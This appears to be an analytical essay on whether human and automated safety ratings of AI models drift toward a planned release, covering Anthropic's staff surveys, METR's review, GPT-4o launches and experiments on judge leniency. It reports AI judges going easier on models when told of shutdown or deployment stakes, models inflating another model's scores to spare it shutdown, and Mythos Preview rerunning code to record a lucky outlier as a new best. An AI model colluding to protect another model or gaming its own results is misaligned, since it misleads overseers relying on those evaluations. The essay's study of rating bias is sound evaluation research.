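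The doctors' early leaning did not reliably carry through to their final diagnosis. In one experiment the order of the evidence made no difference, and in another the later evidence had more influence. DeKay suspects that the design was partly responsible, because the later facts came one at a time, each with several questions, while the doctors had received the first three together. If so, going through each piece of contrary evidence separately may limit how much an early opinion biases the final one.

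### Ratings that have consequences

Managers tend to rate their staff higher when the ratings are used for decisions such as pay rises and promotions. Jawahar and Williams (1997) combined 22 studies in *Where All the Children Are Above Average* and found that ratings for these administrative purposes averaged about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. If ratings follow a normal distribution, that difference would move an average employee from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The difference was larger when practising managers rated real subordinates than in laboratory settings.

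Predecisional distortion may not explain an inflated performance rating, because a manager may know that someone's work is mediocre and rate it higher to avoid an argument or help a colleague get a raise. The rating is still higher because of what will happen next, and an AI company would have the same problem if staff softened a rating to spare the colleagues who built the model. The remedy might differ, though, because someone who sincerely misreads the evidence doesn't know the rating is inflated and so can't simply decide to stop, as a manager who inflates it on purpose can.

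The managers' results compare ratings given for different purposes, so they also don't show what happens when a particular decision is already planned. A manager filling in a pay review may not know whether the company intends to give anyone a raise.

### What carries over to a safety team

Safety teams work under some of the conditions that produce distortion. Test results arrive one after another, staff form an opinion before the last one is in, and much of the evidence is open to interpretation. Distortion tends to be smaller for exact figures than for verbal descriptions, so it may affect staff opinions about a model more than their reading of a test score. But scores also need interpreting. Anthropic, for example, had to decide what a 427-fold speed-up implied about a model's ability to do research.

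However, raters do not always favour the decision they expect. In most of these experiments, people favoured an option because of something they had read about it. An engineer may know that executives want to launch in June and privately think the model is dangerous. For that engineer, "don't release" is the leading option, and the coherence theory predicts that ambiguous results will look worse than they are. Knowing the plan makes ratings drift toward release only if raters come to share the executives' preference, or at least start from it. Wilks' results with auditors suggest that junior professionals do this with a superior's view, but they cover only one profession and one type of judgement.

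The sizes of these shifts are harder to apply to safety ratings than their direction. The shift of 0.41 points, about 5% of the width of a 9-point scale, is an average for single facts that the researchers had mostly chosen to be fairly evenly balanced or to favour the other option. A safety rating may also rest on results that can be read only one way, so the 0.41 figure does not justify taking 5 points off a safety score out of 100.

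Participants usually decided in one sitting, while a safety review can take weeks. More time could make an opinion firmer, or it could let someone reassess all the results together from scratch, as the Wake Forest students may have done. Few participants faced real consequences. Distortion averaged 0.43 points when people chose between two real wines, so the effect also occurs with real products, though choosing the wrong wine harms nobody. Boyle and Nye think that higher stakes could make people more impartial or more eager for a consistent story, but their data can't show which.

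The experiments also provide little evidence about which tests a company chooses to run. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which people could choose what information to see. Before deciding, they looked for a balance of positive and negative information, then interpreted it in favour of the option they preferred. This fits the complaint that staff read results too generously better than it fits Williams and Scurrell's complaint that companies choose tests to confirm a launch. But the participants, unlike a company, had no schedule or budget to protect.

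Most participants also worked alone. Boyle and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave different preferences to the members of four-person groups of business students. The researchers found no significant distortion in how a group evaluated new information as long as its members disagreed. Boyle and Nye add that distortion and confidence both rose quickly once the members agreed. A safety panel with one convinced opponent of the launch may therefore read the evidence more fairly than one of the same size whose members all expect to approve it.

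## What the record of AI developers shows

AI developers have not published controlled experiments on their own raters. The evidence from inside the industry consists of system cards, risk reports, a few outside reviews and what employees tell reporters. The best-documented case is the survey that Anthropic used in February 2026 to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Outsiders know the survey's flaws mainly because Anthropic published some details and gave others to METR.

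### The survey of 16 staff

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model and summarised their findings, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the summary. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which protections the model needed. On AI research, where the automated tests were no longer useful, they relied mainly on a survey.

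Anthropic did not decide beforehand how many yes answers would keep it from ruling out that a model was over the threshold. It wrote that it would "broadly expect" a model over the threshold to get many yes answers, from staff in most or all of the company's research areas. Even the five initial worrying answers might have been too few under that loose standard.

Earlier surveys had concentrated on the staff who used Claude most. This one also included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because Anthropic thought heavy users might exaggerate the gains if their work was unusually easy to automate. But Anthropic also acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic noted that these estimates were more modest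 than in previous surveys, but the change in respondents could have lowered them by itself.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the staff survey's title as "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the safety level above the one Anthropic applied to the model. Staff knew what their answers were for, because the survey's opening line described it as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table, and its label referred to abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff therefore read what the company expected before they gave their own view. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

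Eleven of the 16 chose it. When Anthropic contacted the other five, four withdrew their more worrying answers. The fifth never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no in its summary.

The company had good reason to question several of the five, whose answers elsewhere in the survey were inconsistent. Its reason for contacting all five is less clear, and it reported no similar check on the other eleven. Someone who reported an enormous productivity gain but answered "unlikely" might also have been worth questioning.

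An invented example gives an idea of how much a one-sided check matters. Suppose four of the 16 really believe that the model could replace a researcher, and everyone has a one in five chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. The average number of yes answers is

4 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.2 = 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6

Rechecking everybody would bring this to the true figure of 4. Rechecking only the yes answers removes the 2.4 mistaken ones but misses the 0.8 believers who said no by accident, which leaves 3.2. That is too low, although in this example it is closer to the truth than the unchecked figure. The one-sided check also can't turn sincere believers into doubters. The drop from five to none means that the five had misread the question or reconsidered their answers, or that something in the conversations changed their minds.

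A different result probably would not have stopped the launch. Under the policy Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6, a model over this threshold needed a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, plus a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. Because Anthropic was so unsure that the model fell below the threshold, it prepared such a report anyway and published it on February 10, after the launch. This weakens the theory that staff had to reach zero to save the release. They may still have preferred zero, because announcing that the model could do the jobs of Anthropic's junior researchers would have made the launch more awkward.

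### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, reused the survey. Its section on automated research rated the risk of catastrophe "very low". It gave the survey result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" and omitted the first round of answers, which are in the system card. METR began its official review of that section on March 6, with access to the survey questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR (2026) published the review on May 8, although Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

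METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. One significant problem was the "<50%" option, which does not separate a small chance from a large one, as Mowshowitz had also complained. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also doubted that staff can accurately judge what a model can do, particularly what a model they haven't used much might do with better tools. It based this doubt on its own trials of AI and productivity, including one in 2025 in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overrated Opus 4.6's abilities, which would not push the rating toward release.

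METR raised two other significant objections to the argument around the survey. It pointed out that AI might speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by doing the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. The report also treated AI research as an early warning for dangerous progress in other sciences, which METR thought was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for.

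METR classed the small sample as a minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no, up to 17% of the staff could still have believed the answer was yes, because at that rate the chance of 16 no answers is about 5% (0.83¹⁶). But 17% would hardly be the "many" yes answers Anthropic said it expected from a model over the threshold.

The survey's framing and the follow-ups are the parts most relevant to drift, and METR classed both as minor. It thought the title and opening statement could plausibly make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out the threshold, and that the table's label might lead them to understate the model's abilities. It also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than in a survey. It saw no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone in this case, though it had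 seen only summaries. The significant faults, such as the "<50%" option, would have existed even if Anthropic had not planned a launch.

METR treated the miscounted answer as significant. It said the accurate summary was that fifteen participants had put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one had not directly answered. It expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, a word missing from the Risk Report. METR therefore wrote a second version of its review that assumed both corrections, and it still found the evidence inadequate.

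METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. In a separate review of the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) also agreed with Anthropic's rating, but said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public deployment.

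Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6 before those weeks or months of public use. METR's agreement is good evidence that the model was below the threshold, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had shown this by February.

### How Anthropic rated its next models

Anthropic asked 18 staff a similar question about Mythos Preview, the model it declined to release to the public in April. It suspected that talking with staff to clarify their answers would again reduce the number of worrying ones, but this time it published the original answers without doing so.

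| Answer | Opus 4.6, first answers | Opus 4.6, after follow-ups | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already a replacement | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 18 |
| Likely within three months (for Mythos Preview, a 50% chance) | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 4 of 18 |
| Both together | 31% | 0% | 28% |

The uncorrected answers to the two surveys are almost the same, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion both times, even though the final count was zero in one and five in the other. The follow-ups therefore probably did not decide the finding on Opus 4.6. A less favorable reading is that no likely result of this survey would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

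Anthropic described the Mythos Preview answers as consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, objected that this was the wrong test. As a LessWrong commenter restated his point, Anthropic should have asked whether the answers ruled out the model being a replacement, and Mowshowitz thought they did not. A company might see five yes answers out of 18 shortly before the threshold, or at it, if staff in different jobs had noticed at different times.

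The survey also mattered less by then because Anthropic had rewritten its policy. Previously, a model reached the research threshold if it could replace one junior employee. Now it had to either be able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

For Mythos Preview, the finding rested mainly on what Anthropic called a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic believed the judgement was well informed but admitted that its basis was hard to explain to outsiders. The officer also shares the deployment decision with the chief executive and so must know the release plan, which could influence the rating directly rather than through other people's survey answers.

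Anthropic supported the judgement with examples of the model's mistakes. In one, after Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in search of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. A good researcher would not do this. However, Anthropic found the examples by searching internal reports of problems, and such a search would find failures in almost any model, so the examples illustrate the officer's judgement but don't test it.

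For later models, Anthropic relied on comparisons with its other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 for that reason. The post argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence supports, though it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, which had already been released.

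Judging whether one model is more capable than another is easier than judging whether a model could do a researcher's job, so comparison leaves less room for opinion. But any drift in the first model's rating carries over to every model compared with it. If Anthropic's rating of Mythos Preview was 3 points too favourable, a later model that honest raters find no more capable will be rated with the same 3-point error, even if nobody on the later team cared about the launch.

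### Two launches of GPT-4o

OpenAI's clearest example of raters knowing the expected decision is the launch of GPT-4o, its flagship model of 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, citing The Washington Post, reports that OpenAI fitted its new tests for catastrophic risk into one week. Leadership had set a launch date in May, and the company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three sources said that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed up the tests to meet the date, and one said, "We basically failed at the process."

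OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said it had completed all the tests on a compressed schedule, but called the approach "just not the best way to do it" and said OpenAI was rethinking it. OpenAI's statement that outside red-teamers worked for several months before the launch is consistent with this, because the single week applied to the new catastrophic-risk tests.

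The party invitations show that staff knew the plan, which outsiders can rarely prove, but not how anyone interpreted the test results. A team with one week may have collected less evidence and still interpreted it fairly, and the main complaint in the article is about haste. Part of the schedule was also flexible, since OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's voice feature until the autumn for more safety tests.

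The other case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, the company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had produced favourable results, and it had no test specifically for flattery. OpenAI released the update based on those results and later called this "the wrong call".

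The testers in this case raised doubts about a product that was about to ship, which was not the answer the company expected. Their superiors gave those doubts less weight than the numbers. If the overall rating drifted, it did so when someone combined the evidence, after the testers had given their opinions.

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on reassuring opinions from staff despite worrying test scores. OpenAI did the opposite, relying on reassuring test results despite its testers' worries. Each company had a reasonable argument, since Anthropic's tests measured narrow skills and OpenAI's testers had only a vague impression to set against data from users. But both also went with the evidence that favoured release. Their standards may have shifted toward whatever supported the launch, or each may have made an honest choice, and two cases are too few to tell which.

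### Ratings that went against a launch

GPT-6.1 Astra is the developers' best example of a severe rating that stopped a launch. In September, OpenAI shelved the release it had planned for October 2026 after concerns arose from alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The company's own researchers reportedly raised the concerns.

One reason for caution is that the expected decision may have changed before the researchers reported. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules after a security breach, and in September raters may no longer have expected a release. Drift follows whatever decision raters expect, so staff who sensed that executives were being cautious might have found it easier to give a severe rating, or even leaned toward one.

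GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is a weaker example, because OpenAI began releasing the model two days later with restrictions on its cyber abilities. Staff may have known that the company could release it this way, which would have made a severe capability rating easier to give than it appears.

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk moved in the same direction over the year. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". By May, it rated the risk "very low" but higher than for models before Mythos Preview, according to the Opus 4.8 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.8*. In July, it still used "very low" for Opus 5. It raised its estimate to "low" in the August Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and gave Opus 5.5 the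 same rating when it released that model in September.

The rating for Opus 5.5 may have little to do with the model itself. Anthropic had already raised its general estimate in August because of the cybersecurity incidents, and could have carried that estimate over into the September system card. Even then, new evidence would have worsened a rating in a document that accompanied a launch.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events up to July 15. The Opus 5 card, dated July 24, nevertheless gave a milder rating than the report. Anthropic might have been more generous in the card because it was tied to a launch, unlike the periodic report. But Anthropic may not have understood the incidents by July 24, and the Risk Report covers all of the company's models while the card covers one. The Opus 5.5 card is also evidence against the launch explanation,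 because Anthropic used the harsher rating there even though it was launching a product.

### Why none of these cases measures drift

None of these cases includes a second rating of the same evidence by people who did not expect a release. The closest is a statement by METR, an outside reader, that it would probably have disagreed with the company's rating of "very low" on the evidence in the Risk Report alone.

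However, METR was not a control group. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for weeks when the review began, so the reviewers knew the decision. Anthropic's staff had used the model every day and knew things that the report left out. METR may also demand stronger evidence before it calls a risk very low. Any of these could explain the gap without drift.

A comparison between Anthropic's two surveys has similar problems. The company questioned the worrying answers about Opus 4.6, which it was about to release, but not those about Mythos Preview, which it was not going to release to the public. This is consistent with an upcoming release making people more eager to correct bad news. But the policy had also changed between the surveys. By the time of Mythos Preview, a yes answer no longer meant that a model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic had less reason to check.

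The cases are also not a fair sample. Leaked complaints and shelved flagship models make the news, but nobody outside hears about it when a reviewer reads one ambiguous transcript a little generously, and the reviewer probably doesn't notice either. Developers choose most of what goes into system cards, although they sometimes publish things that embarrass them. The August Risk Report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. Companies that publish less will have fewer known faults, so Anthropic's prominence in this record partly reflects its openness.

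Counting the cases on each side won't show whether ratings drift, because the public record would look much the same either way. If ratings drifted by 3 points at every company, most models would still be clearly above or below the pass mark, some would still fail, and reporters would still write about the failures. Without any drift, some staff would still complain about rushed tests.

A developer could measure drift, but one survey of this size would not be enough. Take the invented safety scale on which individual ratings scatter with a standard deviation of 5 points. If Anthropic had divided its 16 respondents into two groups of eight and told only one group about the launch, the standard error of the difference between the groups would have been

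5 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 2.5 points

A real drift of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the company repeated the exercise for ten models and averaged the results, the standard error would fall to about 0.8 points, and a drift of 3 would be easy to detect. It would be harder to find eight employees who could judge a new model well and had not heard that it was about to launch.

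## Whether automated judges shift when told what their score will cause

A launch is much easier to hide from an automated judge than from employees, because an engineer can delete the sentence that mentions it. The same judge can score the same responses with and without that sentence.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that automated judges usually became more lenient when their instructions mentioned what the scores would cause. Their full results support a smaller and less consistent shift than their summary describes.

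### The same responses with and without the stakes

Gupta and colleagues assembled 1,520 responses to questions from three standard test sets. HarmBench contains requests for harmful help, WildGuard contains real-world attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and MT-Bench contains general questions. The responses were split evenly among clearly safe answers, polite refusals, overtly harmful answers and borderline ones. One borderline answer explained which household chemicals react to give off toxic vapour but left out the safety warnings.

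The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each judged every response as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. The baseline instructions said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The other three added a short note with one of these consequences:

- models with consistently low scores would have to be retrained
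- models with consistently low scores would be permanently shut down
- models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users

That makes 1,520 × 3 × 4 = 18,240 judgements. The researchers measured the effect of each note as a verdict shift:

ΔV = (100 / N) × Σ (vᵢ with the note − vᵢ at baseline)

N is the number of responses, and vᵢ is 1 if the judge called response i unsafe and 0 if safe. A negative ΔV means the judge gave fewer unsafe verdicts with the note than without it.

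The largest highlighted shift came from DeepSeek-R1 on 150 borderline HarmBench responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% when a note said that high scores would lead to deployment. This is a ΔV of −9.8 percentage points, or a relative drop of about 30%.

Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment note to make judges stricter, since a bad model would reach millions of people. They speculate that training on human approval has taught models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high, but they did not test this. In one passage they attribute the 23.3% to the shutdown note, but in their results that figure is for the deployment note, and DeepSeek-R1's figure with the shutdown note is 30.8%.

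### How well the result holds up

The general claim rests on 72 comparisons, one for each combination of judge, note and type of response on HarmBench and WildGuard. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of them as lenient, and calculate that chance would produce so many less than one time in a thousand. But they count a comparison as lenient even if nothing changed. In their full results, unsafe verdicts became rarer in 46 comparisons, became more common in 16 and stayed the same in 10, so even counting these 10 as lenient, the total should be 56, not 58.

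The comparisons are also not independent, because all three notes share one baseline. If DeepSeek-R1 was unusually strict in its baseline run, all three notes would seem to have made it more lenient. Averaging across the three notes leaves 24 results, of which 17 shifted toward leniency, 5 shifted toward strictness and 2 did not change. The same test then gives a probability of just under 1%. That is still evidence of leniency, although even these results are not fully independent, since all three judges scored the same responses.

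Most of the leniency comes from HarmBench, where unsafe verdicts became rarer in 30 of 36 comparisons and more common in 3. On WildGuard they became rarer in 16 and more common in 13. The comparison most relevant to a release uses borderline responses with the deployment note. The most striking result was the three judges' average shift of −7.0 points in this comparison on HarmBench, but their average shift on WildGuard was +0.1.

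The published averages hide this. Gupta and colleagues describe them as covering both test sets, but five of the nine match what HarmBench alone would give. Averages recalculated from their full results are all still negative, but mostly much smaller:

| Judge | Note | Published average ΔV | Recalculated average ΔV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Retraining | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Shutdown | −3.0 | −1.2 |
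| Qwen2.5-72B | Deployment | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Retraining | −3.1 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Shutdown | −2.2 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Deployment | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Retraining | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Shutdown | −2.6 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Deployment | −3.5 | −2.4 |

The overall average is about −1.6 points instead of −2.9. There are exceptions even on HarmBench. According to the text, every judge became more lenient under the retraining and shutdown notes, on every type of response it ever called unsafe. But with the shutdown note, DeepSeek-V3 caught 89.3% of the overtly harmful responses, up from 86.7% at baseline.

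In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues test five individual shifts for significance by comparing how many verdicts flipped from unsafe to safe with how many flipped from safe to unsafe. They report that all five are significant at the 5% level. They describe these as the five largest shifts, but the full results include larger ones in the opposite direction. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 became 11.3 points stricter on refusals to MT-Bench questions with the shutdown note. There are 102 comparisons including MT-Bench, so about five would pass a 5% test by chance.

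The lowest p-value in the appendix is also hard to reproduce. It is for DeepSeek-V3 on 80 borderline MT-Bench answers, where unsafe verdicts fell from 59 to 49. If all ten changes went in the same direction, a two-sided test would give about 0.002. The appendix reports a value below 0.001, which only a one-sided test could give.

What the experiment most lacks is a second baseline run. DeepSeek-R1 ran with a setting that adds some randomness to its answers, so its verdicts would have varied even with identical instructions. Suppose that one borderline verdict in five flips between identical runs. The standard error of ΔV for 150 responses would then be

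√(0.2 / 150) ≈ 3.7 points

A shift of 9.8 points would be unlikely as a single result, but less surprising as the most extreme of 72.

The researchers did not try a note of similar length that mentioned no consequences, either. The judge also read in their notes that it was taking part in, for example, a "critical safety audit", which might change its behaviour by itself. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole note, and the stated consequence may account for only part of that effect.

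Leniency sometimes reduced false alarms. Qwen2.5-72B called 10% of the clearly safe HarmBench responses unsafe at baseline and 7.3% with any of the notes. Some judges also performed poorly without a note. DeepSeek-R1 missed more than a quarter of the overtly harmful HarmBench responses at baseline, which is a much bigger problem for a safety team than a shift of one or two points.

### Expected scores and earlier scores

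The deployment note made a release depend on the score, but it did not tell the judge that anyone expected a release. A judge's prompt that includes the expected score is a closer parallel to an expected decision. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) discovered that they had written such a prompt. They were studying whether models see intentions in the movements of animated triangles, and three automated judges scored the models' descriptions from 0 to 5. For some clips, the prompt gave an expected range, such as 4 to 5, based on human adults' scores.

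After noticing the problem, they deleted the expected range and had the same judges rescore the same descriptions. The average score fell from 2.46 to 2.31, and in a second format of the task it fell from 2.33 to 2.25. The larger drop is only about 7% of the distance from 2.31 to the middle of the expected range, and the study's conclusions did not change. But the judges had scored closer to the range when they were shown it, even though their task was to apply a fixed scoring guide.

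Earlier scores can have a larger effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, which they scored from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt presented the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a "prior score" picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. With this prompt, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell the most, by 0.71 points, which reduced the share of texts it passed by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's fell by only 0.025 points.

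On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was shown a prior score, and the drop was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Presenting the text as a revision without any score lowered the average to 4.80, so the score was not the only influence. The researchers did not test whether a prior score above the pass mark makes a judge more generous.

A test of wrong verdicts used real marketing messages that people had labelled for compliance with a set of rules. In 222 cases, an older system had made a mistake. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the older system's answer. A developer that shows one judge's verdict to a second judge may get a much weaker check than it expects.

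### Reasons written before and after the score

A language model writes one word at a time, so an explanation written after a score can't affect that score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) moved the explanation before the score for a judge that rated the quality of 54 collections of computer code. Exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, with the wording of the criteria unchanged. Four earlier rounds of rewriting the criteria had not raised agreement above the original 46.3%.

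Those figures correspond to 28 matches out of 54, against 23 just before the change and 25 at the start. The gain is small and comes from single runs. In addition, 39 of the 54 reference scores came from another model, which its makers had first adjusted to match senior engineers. The result supports asking for reasons first, but it is weak evidence of how much that helps.

Writing reasons first may not protect a judge from a hint in its prompt. Gupta and colleagues asked for the verdict before the reason, but DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length before giving its verdict and still produced their main example of leniency. On a summarisation task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that showing GPT-4.1 a prior score lowered its average rating by 0.43 points normally and by 0.63 when they told it to analyse each criterion first.

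Gupta and colleagues argue that engineers can't catch the bias by reading the model's reasoning. They searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for words such as "retrain", "decommission" and "consequence", and report no matches in 4,560 judgements made with a note. They treat this result as a lower bound because a keyword search can miss a paraphrase, and a model can respond to a note without writing about it.

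The search may not have worked as intended, though, because a count of exactly zero is odd. The list also includes "production" and "permanently", which would probably appear by chance somewhere in thousands of discussions of dangerous requests. The full results also contain only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgements, and most of the missing ones are from MT-Bench.

Other research offers stronger evidence that context can influence automated judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes judges that favoured responses labelled as recent and rarely mentioned the label in their written reasons.

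Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, examined models' internal activity instead. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer A. They compared each model's answers with and without the hint to see when the hint had changed them. Then they trained a probe, a small statistical model that makes predictions from the internal activity. They left out cases in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

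The probe could partly predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer before the model had written any reasoning. When comparing a random case in which the model would switch with a random case in which it wouldn't, the probe had a 65% to 82% chance of scoring the first case higher, compared with 50% for guessing. The early probe also did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which had read all of the reasoning, at telling whether a model chose the hinted answer because of the hint or would have chosen it anyway.

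In these cases, at least some of the written reasoning seems to justify an answer that the model was already likely to give. This resembles predecisional distortion in people. However, the hints included a specific answer, while a note about deployment includes only a consequence. Nobody has shown that stated stakes have the same effect inside a judge. Using a probe also requires access to the judge's internal activity, which a developer has for its own models but usually not for a rival's.

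### Newer judges and reworded policies

The three judges in the stakes experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and no repeat of it on 2026 models seems to have appeared. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) summarises tests of related behaviour in a different setting, where some recent models inflated another model's evaluation scores to save it from being shut down.

A different test of newer judges has the repeated baseline that the stakes experiment lacks. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changed the wording of the safety policy that a judge had to apply, while keeping its meaning. For example, they moved the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front. Three people checked that rewritten policies meant the same as the original. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times to see how often a judge changed its verdict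 for no reason. They then calculated

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on a rerun

GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts even when the prompt stayed the same, and roughly 7% to 9% under individual rewordings. After subtracting that baseline, the average excess was 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. The average was 3.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. The largest excess for a single type of rewording was 10.4 points, when the researchers rearranged the policy's sentences for Gemini 3 Flash.

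The judges did respond to the policy's meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. But some judges also respond to meaningless changes.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large frontier model in the test, had no excess flips. This is some evidence that better judges are less sensitive to irrelevant wording, but it comes from one model, and the test did not mention stakes. A model might be good at recognising that two policies are equivalent and still become more lenient when told that a launch depends on its verdict.

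Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee. These additions changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Text that doesn't mention consequences can therefore change a verdict, so the stakes experiment needed a neutral note for comparison. But the added details mostly made judges stricter, so this result doesn't suggest that any extra text would have produced the leniency that Gupta and colleagues found.

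### Leaving the stakes out

A judge doesn't need to know what will happen to a model to decide whether its response is harmful. Engineers producing release ratings can therefore leave the stakes out of the judge's prompt with almost no downside, even if the size of the effect is unsettled. They can leave out expected scores and earlier verdicts for the same reason.

Telling the judge to ignore such information is less reliable. Kapetanovic and colleagues warned judges to disregard prior scores. The warning removed the average accuracy loss from a wrong earlier label on the marketing messages, but it did not help on the summarisation task, where the prior score still lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.46 points.

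Deleting a sentence from the instructions may not remove every mention of a release. A transcript from a long test might contain an email about the launch, or a file name might include "release candidate". The test designer may have added such details to make the scenario realistic, so the engineer would have to decide whether the judge needs them to interpret what the model did.

A developer could also measure the effect on its own judge, using a neutral note for comparison and repeated runs to measure the ordinary variation. If 10% of verdicts differed between two runs for any reason, the standard error of the average shift across 4,000 transcripts would be √(0.1/4,000), or 0.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 1.6 points. This would require 8,000 judgements, fewer than half as many as Gupta and colleagues collected. To test for drift as defined earlier, the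 non-neutral note should mention a planned release date as well as a consequence of the score.

The stakes experiment is only weak evidence that people would drift without a financial incentive, and it can't show how much of a human rater's drift would remain if the company removed that incentive. The average shift was small and came mostly from one test set. Language models also learn from human writing, which has many examples of people being lenient when a lot depends on their opinion.

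Removing the stakes from a judge's prompt protects only the judge's score, because the staff and executives who interpret that score would still know about the launch.

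## Whether blinding the rater helps

Employees hear about launches in meetings and from coworkers, so editing a prompt isn't enough to blind them. Most of the evidence on whether blinding people works comes from medicine, and the closest parallel to a planned release comes from house appraisals. In both fields, people who knew the hoped-for result tended to give ratings closer to it, though the medical studies disagree about how much. AI researchers have tried hiding a model's name from raters, but nobody seems to have published a test of hiding a planned release from the people who rate a model's safety.

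### What a developer could hide

| What the rater doesn't know | Bias this removes | Context the rater loses |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is | The effect of its reputation, and loyalty to the colleagues who built it | Known weaknesses of earlier versions, and experience of using this one |
| The planned decision and date | Drift itself | Who will use the model and with which safeguards, unless someone supplies this separately |
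| Earlier ratings | The pull of a colleague's or superior's opinion | Mistakes and warning signs that earlier raters found |
| The capability threshold | The temptation to land on the convenient side of it | Which distinctions matter most, and so where to look hardest |

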